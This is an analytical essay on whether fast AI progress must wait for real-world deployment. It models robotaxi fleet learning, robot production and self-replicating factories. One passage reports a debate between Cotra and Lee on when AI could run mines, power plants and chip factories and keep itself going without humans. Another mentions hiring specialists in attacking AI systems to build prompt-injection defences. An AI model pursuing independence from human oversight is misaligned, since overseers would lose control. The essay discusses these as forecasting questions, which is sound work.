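4. Simulation can't fix it either, because an AI can't grade tasks it doesn't yet understand, and because some of the data depend on choices people haven't yet made.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

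Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI systems' abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while remaining far from able to practise law. Developers also seem to add skills piecemeal. An engineer at Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, may spend a week correcting a single failure. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI has since begun to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. This is compatible with Reed's premise because computers can check proofs, which lets AI practise mathematics entirely within a data centre.

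The second and third steps depend on a difference between describing a task and doing it. A program is made of text, so the internet contains millions of finished examples of programming, but for most other work it contains advice and commentary. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The comparison suits physical work particularly well, because a repair manual has instructions for freeing a seized bolt but no record of how the wrench felt just before the bolt snapped.

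Few physical tasks have no records at all of being done. There are films of people doing most of them, and anyone with a robot can make more records. If a task had none, even a learner that needed a thousandth as much data would have nothing to learn from.

Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. First, automatic grading is unreliable. On SWE-Bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people reveal what they want only through the choices they make in markets. No simulator can supply those choices in advance, because nobody has made them yet.

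The Hayekian reason for waiting for deployment is weak for physics, since whether a gripper drops a glass depends on friction rather than anyone's preferences. But it does apply to how cyclists react to driverless cars, because that reaction didn't exist before the cars did and may change as they become common.

The fifth step does not fully follow from the others. Reed concedes that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be slow and expensive, but it would provide data without deployment. The argument therefore supports the claim that takeoff must wait for real-world experience, but that experience may not have to come from serving customers.

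### Delays in gathering experience

Even a company with plenty of money might not get that experience quickly. Reed gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Suppose every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered an AI's questions. Reed suspects the AI company would need months of recordings before it could start, its first attempt would fail, and its researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff by several years.

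Expert help can be scarce too. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that building environments for defending against malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and that only a limited number are available to hire.

Sceptics also see a catch-22 in using AI to generate the missing data, but it seems more likely to slow early progress than to prevent it. A model can't produce realistic examples of messy real situations until it understands them, and it needs such examples to understand them. But that understanding doesn't have to come all at once. A little real data can improve a simulator, which can then help a machine get good enough to collect more. For example, half an hour of human driving was enough to make simulated cars noticeably better at fitting in with traffic.

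In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Besides the safety limits that slowed self-driving, they identify limits on learning many things at once. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its staff can use it but have never written it down. Developers may therefore have to go through the loop separately in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules can prevent them from pooling the results. Where learning requires experiments on people, Narayanan and Kapoor think societies shouldn't let companies scale up those experiments quickly, even if it were possible.

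They also doubt that one discovery would make AI learn efficiently at everything. Language models can already pick up some tasks, but not others, from a few examples in a prompt. Narayanan concludes on a slide that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

They claim that change will take decades however fast AI methods improve. This is a stronger claim than Reed's, and it depends on electricity and computers being good precedents for AI. Those technologies couldn't learn a trade or help install themselves. An AI that could do both would remove some of the delays that slowed their adoption, though not those caused by regulators and cautious customers.

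### How far better research could go without the world

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues the other side in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The essay accepts that data could run short in each of three phases.

| Phase | What happens | What could run short | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Present trends continue until AI matches people at AI research | Records of skills such as judging which experiment to run | Possibly a significant delay |
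| Software intelligence explosion | AI improves AI software very quickly in a data centre | Examples better than human work, and material on newly invented techniques | A slowdown, but unlikely to more than double the length of the phase |
| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of occupations | Records of how people do most jobs | Within about a year, AI learns to automate most work in competitive industries |

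According to Forethought, the second phase doesn't need ever more data, because progress there means getting the same ability from less data and computing. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. Getting better data is harder. Today's developers can pay experts to demonstrate a skill, but an AI that has overtaken the experts has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for longer.

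New techniques have another drawback, the "paradigm tax". AI learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. When it invents a new method, no such material exists, so it may be worse at using the new method than the old ones. It can write practice material, but that takes time and computing power.

Forethought maintains that the shortage doesn't prevent acceleration because it lengthens every step by about the same proportion. In its example, one step would have taken four months and the next one month. The shortage makes both take 50% longer, so they take six months and a month and a half, and the second is still faster. The second step would take as long as the first only if the shortage multiplied its length by six, which is four times the first step's factor of 1.5.

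That leaves a fair margin, but the essay assumes the roughly equal burden rather than measuring it. Each new technique might be further from anything people have written about, which would increase the burden. The burden would shrink if AI also got better at learning from small amounts of material.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed many AI researchers, doubts the second phase for a different reason. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he finds it very implausible that automated researchers who can't learn as well as children will discover how to build something that can. People have failed to solve that problem for most of a century. His doubt carries less weight after a year in which AI produced original mathematics and took over most of the coding at leading AI companies. Weak learners can evidently make discoveries, at least where a computer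 can check the answer. It is also fairly easy to check on digital tasks whether one learning method is better than another.

### A year to learn everyone's job

In Forethought's third phase, the AI still knows little about most jobs but can learn them from about as much experience as a person needs, or less. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours, nearly seven times the 100,000 hours of robotics data that Scale AI initially collected. If only one person does a job, the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

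Companies may refuse to share such data, since an AI trained on one firm's methods could later help its rivals. Forethought suggests AI developers could afford to pay more than a company's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. They could also promise to use the trained AI only inside that company. The second arrangement is more believable, but it slows learning because nobody pools the data.

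Forethought also gives an example of how the sale could fail. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sell, the industry's profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it now controls the scarce ingredient. Each company would prefer to be the one that holds out, so the deal may never happen, even though all three would gain from it. Robotaxi companies already guard operating details that could help their competitors.

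Head cameras also record office work better than manual work. An accountant's screen shows nearly everything that matters, but a film of a plumber leaves out the force on the wrench and most of the mistakes a beginner will make. Human apprentices fill these gaps by trying the work themselves after watching for a while. A robot that learned as well as a person would also have to practice on real pipes, though the 300 years of recordings would reduce how much practice it needed.

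### Whether a better learner would transfer

An AI developed on digital tasks might learn poorly from physical ones. Forethought answers this objection by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people use learning abilities that evolved on the savanna to study string theory.

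AI companies could also look for transfer on purpose, which evolution never did. They would develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and keep the methods that carried over. Reed objects that nobody can tell which learning method is better without testing them on a real and varied set of problems. The proposed test includes some real problems, so the disagreement is about how many would be enough.

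These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but the argument also requires that it work there with little data. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each game and could play as many games as needed, and transformers that control robots still need a great deal of robot data. Humans are the only example of a system that can learn in a new field from little data.

The human example is weakest for physical skills. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that evolution may have given people a lot of help with seeing, hearing and moving. He was keen on cars at five, and could probably already recognise them well enough to drive. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concludes that people must also have a better general way of learning than current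 AI has. If he is right, an AI with that general ability would learn accountancy as people do, but it might still lack the help from evolution that a child has in learning to catch a ball.

Patel thinks the inherited part must be small because the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading AI models take up terabytes (*The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). The genome therefore has no room for a trained network, and evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning. This is a good argument against inheriting large amounts of knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a few well-chosen hints that save a child thousands of hours. Developers may be able to give robots similar hints by training them in simulation first.

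Larger models of the present kind won't get there by themselves, on Patel's reckoning. The scaling laws he uses have the form

error = minimum + P/N^α + R/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and P, R, α and β are constants. When a developer divides a training budget well, the two fractions are about the same size. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could roughly double without raising the error. With β near 0.28, that allows D to fall about tenfold. Patel puts people's advantage over these models at thousands to millions of times, so only a different way of learning could close the gap. Both Reed's doubts and Forethought's hopes therefore concern methods that researchers haven't yet found.

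### From remote work to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, offers a shorter route to physical skill that doesn't need superintelligence. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Such an AI could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation. Together, remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, quick control and learning on the job. An AI with those abilities has what it needs to operate machinery.

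He adds that the machines already exist or would be easy to build. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. Once AI can take the operator's place, companies will have a reason to build general-purpose machines for it to control.

The conclusion follows almost automatically from the definition, because operating a robot from another room is a remote job. Reed could accept the whole argument and still deny that automating AI research would produce an AI that can do every remote job. An AI might be superb at designing other AIs and still be unable to do an animator's job, let alone steer a robot arm. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI. His argument shows that physical work needs no separate leap in intelligence once an AI can do all other remote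 work. The dispute over whether takeoff must wait for deployment is largely about how an AI reaches that point.

He treats slow adoption as a few years' delay, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the AI is already skilled and only needs factories to install it. But if the AI also acquires its skill through adoption, slow adoption delays the arrival of AGI as well as its use.

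### Bodies or brains

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going and expand if every human died. It would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories it depends on. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

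Cotra thinks bad brains limit the usefulness of today's humanoid robots more than bad bodies do. Lee expects that AI might be clever enough within ten years but still lack suitable bodies. He says robot hands are far less sensitive and precise than human ones, and that robots cost too much to power, maintain and repair.

Teleoperation can test the first complaint. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the hardware is good enough for that job, and an AI that fails with the same robot has a control problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem", because people can do useful work with current robots after very little training. The podcast later estimated that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar arm or humanoid within hours.

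This test can underrate a robot's body. AgiBot's robots, for example, did better on their own than when people operated them. But a person may also fail with a robot hand because the hand has so little sense of touch. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors and another model has 17.

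A robot that can't sense the start of a slip won't collect data on it, however widely it is deployed or however well it learns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is pessimistic for this reason, according to the discussion between Cotra and Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks predicts that current robots won't become dexterous no matter how much investors spend on training them.

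How much this matters depends on how many jobs need a good hand. Binder observes that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers can also bolt a tool to a robot arm so the robot doesn't have to grip it. Lee partly agrees, suggesting that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still be very useful if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

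His second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that an hour of successful teleoperation doesn't show that a robot can work for a year. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so its owner has to keep sending it back to the factory. He also remembers trying Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well and be ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but suspects a combination of reliability, human maintenance and thin profit margins.

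That example is weak evidence about an AI that can design and repair its own robots, but it does suggest that finding and redesigning the parts that wear out may take longer than learning to deliver a lunch. Inference Magazine points out that an AI can test a better AI researcher inside a computer, but has to build better robot hardware to test it. Simulation can't fully replace a month of hard use as a test of an artificial skin.

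### Learning every job at once

Some people who think AI must learn on the job expect such learning to speed up takeoff. Patel (2025) complains in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that language models don't improve with experience the way an employee does. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, so that no student learns to play.

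An AI that learned on the job would have a big advantage over people, because its copies could combine what they learned. One copy might spend a month repairing lifts while another worked in a bakery, and afterwards every copy could do both. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The AI might in effect become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032.

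Sutskever described something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast later that year. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether many copies pooling their lessons would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

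On this view, the AI would have to wait for its first jobs, but each job would make the next easier to get, and thousands of copies could learn at the same time. This extends Musk's remark about one car teaching all the others to every occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that employers may not let the copies share what they learn at work with copies elsewhere. If they are right about tacit knowledge and privacy, the copies would learn in parallel but couldn't fully combine what they learned.

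Combining what different copies learn may also be technically difficult. The researcher Beren Millidge has suggested, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, that specialised copies could do jobs and then send what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. AgiBot's 96 robots pooled their experience in this way on a single task. Merging lessons from different jobs, such as lift repair and baking, is harder because new training can damage old skills.

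In December 2025, Patel didn't expect the first company with such a learner to leave the others behind. He thought early versions would work badly, rivals would see how they worked and copy them, and human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also argued that slow adoption doesn't explain why AI isn't yet doing most office work, because if the models could really learn like people, companies would take them on faster than they hire staff. This is a poor guide to robots, though, because they need bodies as well as software, and a company that wants a robot plumber may have to wait for somebody to build one.

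### How much experience, and how long it takes

Reed, Forethought and Patel all expect AI to learn from the world at some point. They disagree about how much real experience a much better learner would need for each task, and about whether many machines could gather it at the same time.

Comparisons with people give a rough idea of how much room there is for improvement. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By the podcast's estimate, Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager gathered in those hours and the 16 years before them.

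That estimate depends heavily on whether one counts only driving practice or all waking experience. A 16-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours in total. The models in Waymo's scaling study learned from 447,000 hours of driving, which is 22,000 times the teenager's practice but only about five times the teenager's waking hours. Those were research models, and a complete self-driving car needs other training too, much of it in simulation. Still, a system that learned to drive as efficiently as a person might need far less practice on the road but not much less experience overall.

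Machines already need little practice to learn some narrow tasks. AgiBot's fleet learned to pack phones almost without failure by pooling practice over a single day. A better learner would matter more for tasks with many rare events, where it could help in two ways. It could need fewer examples of each event, which would reduce failures but leave the learning exponent in the rare-event calculation unchanged. It could also handle an event correctly the first time, without having encountered it before. Forethought expects these two abilities to improve together. If only the first improves, a fleet will still have to drive a long way to find the rare events.

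More machines help only with the part of learning that they can share. Suppose a task needs H hours of experience, and n robots each practise for u hours a day. The work has to happen in r rounds, and each round adds a delay of d days for retraining, testing and waiting for results. The total is

days = H/(n × u) + r × d

Suppose a hypothetical task needs a million hours of experience, and 1,000 robots each practise for 20 hours a day. Gathering the experience takes 50 days. If there are six rounds, each with a six-week delay like that of Waymo's work-zone fix, the delays add 252 days, for a total of 302. A learner that needs only a hundredth of the experience gathers it in half a day, but the total falls only to about 253 days.

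Automated research could also shorten the delays by retraining faster, testing more in simulation and choosing experiments that make some rounds unnecessary. It couldn't do much about results that take time to appear. A thousand elbow joints running for nine hours add up to a year of use, but they won't reveal a part that wears out in the eighth month. People's habits around driverless vehicles may also take years to settle, however many vehicles there are. Optimists largely accept this kind of delay. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that AI would have to wait for some experiments, according to Transformer.

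Safety testing falls partly into each category. Showing that a car has fewer than one serious failure per million miles takes 3 million miles of driving. A fleet as big as Waymo's in spring 2026 could drive that far in less than a week, while 50 cars driving at the same rate would need about 46 weeks. But a car that learns on every trip is always running untested software, so its operator would have to freeze the software for each test or release what the fleet has learned in batches. An operator with many cars already in service could finish those tests much sooner than a newcomer with an equally good learning system.

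## How to forecast when deployment and capability feed each other

Forecasters usually take two steps to predict when a new machine will be widely used. They estimate when it will be good enough, then add some years for adoption. Someone who expects delivery robots to be good enough in 2030 and allows five years for adoption will forecast wide use in 2035.

A forecast that robots will be good enough in 2030 and that adoption will take five more years goes wrong if the robots have to learn on the job. Suppose they need 100 million hours of real work to become good enough. To gather that by 2030, 5,000 robots would have to work 5,000 hours a year for four years. If companies put that many to work, much of the adoption will have happened before 2030, so five more years is too long. If they don't, the robots won't be good enough in 2030. The two errors might cancel out, but only by luck.

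Forecasting capability separately from deployment also leads forecasters to misjudge policy. If delivery robots learn by working, a ban from 2027 to 2029 could delay them by up to two years, but these forecasters would expect no delay because the ban ends before they think the robots will be ready. Their margins of error will probably be too narrow as well, since slow adoption delays capability, which slows adoption further.

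### A model of the loop

The model car's quality followed Q = A × E^b, where A is the state of research and E is experience. To close the loop, let the miles driven each year depend on quality:

miles per year = c × Q^a

The exponent a measures how strongly use responds to quality. If a = 1, a car that is twice as good gets driven twice as much each year. If a = 3, it gets driven eight times as much, perhaps because regulators, customers and investors all respond at once. The constant c covers everything else, such as the number of cities that allow the service.

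Miles per year are also the rate at which experience grows. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

dE/dt = c × A^a × E^(ab)

Without research progress, the outcome depends only on the product ab. A convenient way to track it is to divide a fleet's total miles by its miles per year, which gives the time the fleet would need to double its experience at its present pace.

| Value of ab | How experience grows | Time to double at the present pace |
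|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Eventually as a power of time, t^(1/(1 − ab)) | Lengthens by 1 − ab years every year |
| Exactly 1 | Exponentially | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | Faster than exponentially, reaching infinity at a finite date | Shortens by ab − 1 years every year |

No fleet will drive infinitely many miles, so growth with ab above 1 continues only until another constraint limits it. This growth can also start slowly. If ab is 1.05 and a fleet could double its experience in a year, the formula gives infinite experience after 20 years.

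### Why small errors matter

Take b = 0.3, the bottom of the usual range for Duane's rule. A tenfold gain in quality then needs 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times the experience. How long that takes depends on a. For a fleet that started from nothing, with ab below 1, the time since it started has to grow by a factor of

10^(1/b − a)

With a = 1 that is about 215, and with a = 3 it is about 2.2. A service that has been running for five years would become ten times as good when it was more than 1,000 years old if a = 1, and about 11 years old if a = 3.

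| Learning exponent b | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 215 times | 22 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.35 | 72 times | 7.2 times | Runaway |
| 0.4 | 32 times | 3.2 times | Runaway |

Nobody knows either exponent well enough to choose a cell. The AgiBot phone-packing results fitted any b from about 0.35 to 2, and almost nobody has tried to measure a. A single forecast date for a coupled system is therefore more precise than the evidence can support.

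The thousand-year figure assumes that research stops, which it won't. If A grows at a steady rate h, measured in logarithms, and ab is below 1, experience eventually settles into exponential growth and quality grows at

h / (1 − ab)

Suppose research alone would double quality every two years. With ab = 0.3, the loop shortens the doubling time to about 17 months, so the usual two-step method would not be far off. With ab = 0.9, the doubling time falls to less than two and a half months. If a = 3, companies would then also have to increase their driving eightfold every two and a half months, which is faster than any car factory could supply the cars.

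### What stops the curve

The loop can't start until the machine is good enough for somebody to allow it on the road. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that in physical AI nobody can hit refresh. If a regulator or a cautious company requires 100,000 miles per serious failure, a car that manages 90,000 gets no driverless miles. Research, simulation, staged practice or supervised driving has to supply the remaining improvement. A small improvement that takes the car past the threshold can allow millions of driverless miles, so a is not really constant. It is close to infinite at the threshold and may be small elsewhere.

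Once a fleet has permission to grow, its cars still have to be built. Waymo plans to go from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October, according to people familiar with the matter. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) first reported the plan. Waymo had not commented when *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) relayed it, along with an intermediate target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The 2026 target looks harder to meet, because it requires nearly 400 new cars a week for ten weeks, compared with about 230 a week in 2027.

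Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that besides cars, Waymo needs remote staff and depot workers to vacuum the cars and plug them in. Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty when it had 3,000 vehicles. At that ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470.

Waymo's cars each drive roughly 1,000 miles a week. If they keep that up and the fleet grows evenly between the reported targets, Waymo's driverless total would rise from 271 million miles in mid-2026 to about 1.1 billion at the end of 2027. With b = 0.3, four times the experience would make the cars about 50% better. But a fleet that stayed at 4,000 cars would still gain enough experience to become about 25% better. The 16,000 extra cars would therefore carry many more passengers, but would make the driving only about a fifth better than it would be without them.

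Permits make c jump rather than grow smoothly. Collins lists London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada among Waymo's planned markets, and a permit in any of them could open a whole city in one day, whether or not the software had recently improved.

The last limit is the time needed to retrain and check. If a release takes d days to prepare, today's quality depends on the experience the fleet had d days ago:

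Q(t) = A × E(t − d)^b

A delay of d days between gathering experience and deploying software trained on it is enough to prevent infinite growth at a finite date, because the fleet's pace over the next d days depends on experience it already has. A delay of a few weeks has little other effect when b, the exponent relating quality to experience, is low. A fleet that doubles its experience during a six-week release cycle always runs software trained on half of what it has seen, which lowers its quality by about 19% if b = 0.3.

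### How fast anyone can build robots

Robots are further from mass production than cars. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots were produced in 2025 and how quickly production has been doubling.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
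| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They distrust the humanoid trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Sudden demand would speed up growth in the slower categories. In the cases they consider most comparable, such as American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine, sudden demand raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

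A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year.

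Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand takes off at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might be making 5 to 10 million. That would still be a small workforce compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

Half a million humanoids working 20 hours a day would still collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about three months. Production will therefore stop limiting how much robots learn before it stops limiting how much work they do. An adoption lag after the capability date makes sense here, because people will want far more robots for work than developers need for collecting training data.

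### Why young fleets learn fast

A fleet's quality depends on how many times it has doubled its experience, and early doublings take fewer miles. At the pace 凤凰网 reported in December 2026, Tesla would double its reported 10 million miles in about 43 days. At its April-to-June pace, Waymo would need more than five quarters to double its 271 million, even though it was driving more than twice as far each week as Tesla. With b = 0.3, a doubling would raise either company's quality by about 23%.

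A young fleet improves quickly only if it is allowed to drive and has enough cars. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and only one year to drive the next 10 million. In its first decade, Waymo had neither a finished product nor many cars.

The 43-day figure also depends on what counts as experience. Tesla's supervised total rose from about 7.3 billion miles in January 2026 to 10 billion in May, and at that pace it would take about 15 months to double. If supervised miles get full credit, Tesla's fleet is about as mature as Waymo's and has no period of rapid learning ahead of it. Waymo's view that only driverless miles really matter implies that Tesla is now improving much faster than Waymo.

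The doubling times can also be used to estimate ab roughly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives Waymo's total at the end of September 2025. The total rose to about 170 million miles at the end of the year, more than 220 million in March, according to Waymo (2026), and 271 million in June. Dividing each total by the miles added that quarter gives a doubling time of about 4.0 quarters in December, 4.4 in March and 5.4 in June. The doubling time lengthened by about 0.7 quarters per quarter, which suggests an ab of about 0.3.

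A month and a half before December, Tesla's robotaxi fleet was driving 129,713 km (about 80,600 miles) a day, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026). The fleet had driven about 3.1 million miles by then, so at that pace it would have doubled its total in 38 days. The later doubling time was similar, at 43 days, although the daily pace had nearly tripled in between. A steady doubling time suggests that ab is about 1.

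Putting either number into the model would be a mistake. Any fleet that grows exponentially will appear to have an *ab* of 1, even if its owner just buys more cars every month and the software never improves. Nordhaus's warning about learning curves applies here too. Waymo's figure has a separate problem because its 271 million miles come from five metropolitan areas, which leaves out driving in its newer cities, and because its freeway pause fell in the final quarter. To estimate *a*, a forecaster would need to measure how much driving increased after quality improved, with money and permits unchanged. Waymo's airbag-crash reduction hardly changed while its mileage doubled, so something other than measured safety probably drove much of its growth.

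### Robots that build robots

A taxi can't build another taxi, but a robot could help build another robot. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. It therefore begins where the problem of learning physical skill ends. It describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them advice and reorganises their factories. Forethought guesses that workers become twice as productive and organisations three times, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers switch jobs. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold, once.
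2. Robot factories run without people. The robots make the parts, machines and factories needed to make more robots.
3. Nanotechnology takes over, with very small machines building larger things. Small things reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that output were new buildings and machines, capital would double in about two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this. The other calculation starts from the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000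 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Accounting for new factories raises that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one.

These are rough estimates, and Forethought presents them as such. Its appendix ends with "a few years", and the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years. The calculation also assumes that all of the robots' output goes into making more robots. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledges that people today reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

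Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
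| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gave no raw data. Three doublings of production roughly halve the cost if each doubling cuts it by about 20%, as in Wright's aircraft factories. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses the same 20% to estimate that a thousandfold rise in production would cut a humanoid's cost from $100,000 to about $10,000.

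When the cost of a robot halves, the same robots can make new ones twice as fast. If each doubling takes a year at first and the cost halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. Forethought's likely range is one to five doublings per halving, which puts that maximum between two and ten years. Something else, such as energy or mining, would have to limit growth before then.

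This is runaway growth, and it doesn't need an unusually steep learning curve. Robots that make robots at a fixed cost already grow exponentially, so any learning pushes them above 1 in the model. A driving fleet doesn't reproduce itself, so its growth depends entirely on how well it learns and how people respond. We can therefore consistently expect robotaxis to grow slowly and self-replicating factories to grow fast, though the factories' growth couldn't begin until robots had learned the work.

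Some of the entries in the table measure research spending instead of units made. *The Industrial Explosion* applies them to robots in a footnote by assuming that twice as many robots means twice as much robot research, since there would be more data and more machines to experiment on. The forecast therefore includes a deployment feedback loop whose strength is assumed rather than measured.

### A steeper curve or a one-time gain

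One reader thought in the comments that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings than people to halve a cost, because it would learn more from each one. The author replied that it might learn ten times as much from every robot made, but that this would be a one-time gain. If people would reach one-month doubling times with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach them with 10 billion, and would then follow the same curve as people.

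The reader doubted that ten-year-olds running the robot factories would need only ten times the production to match adult engineers. The author agreed, but thought the children would hit a plateau. The author saw no reason for the superintelligence to have a permanently steeper curve, which would mean its advantage grew from tenfold to more than a thousandfold as production rose. The reader replied that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, while earlier builders may have needed a thousand failures. The author then accepted that new ways of organising research might produce gains so large and gradual that they would look like a steeper curve.

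In the model, this is a dispute about whether intelligence raises A or b. Learning ten times as much from each mile is like driving ten times the miles, which doubles quality once if b = 0.3. Every date comes sooner, but ab doesn't change, so growth stays slow. With a = 3, raising b from 0.3 to 0.35 moves ab from 0.9 to 1.05, which turns slow growth into runaway growth.

The rare-event calculation mostly supports the author. Needing fewer examples of each event did not change the exponent in that calculation, and neither would handling a fixed share of new events correctly the first time. The exponent changes only if the learner's advantage grows as events become rarer. That could happen if the learner reasoned about strange situations from general principles, as an engineer does with a bridge. AgiBot's two ways of training its fleet offer weak evidence that the training method can change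 the slope.

### What to track

A forecaster can't measure a and b directly, but several observable quantities depend on them.

| What to track | Favours a slow course | Favours a sudden course | Favours a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double experience at the present pace | Lengthens each quarter | Holds steady or shortens | Lengthens without limit as driving dries up |
| Failures per mile on familiar streets | Fall by a fifth or less per doubling of miles | Fall by a third or more per doubling | Don't fall |
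| New kinds of failure per million miles | Decline slowly | Decline quickly | Stay level or rise |
| What follows a real improvement | A few more cars | Permits, orders and investment together | Nothing, because the machine is still below the minimum |
| Time from a failure to a fix across the fleet | Stays at several weeks | Shortens | Lengthens, and old faults return |
| Factories, gearboxes, depots and staff | Grow with demand | Are ready before demand arrives | Sit idle |

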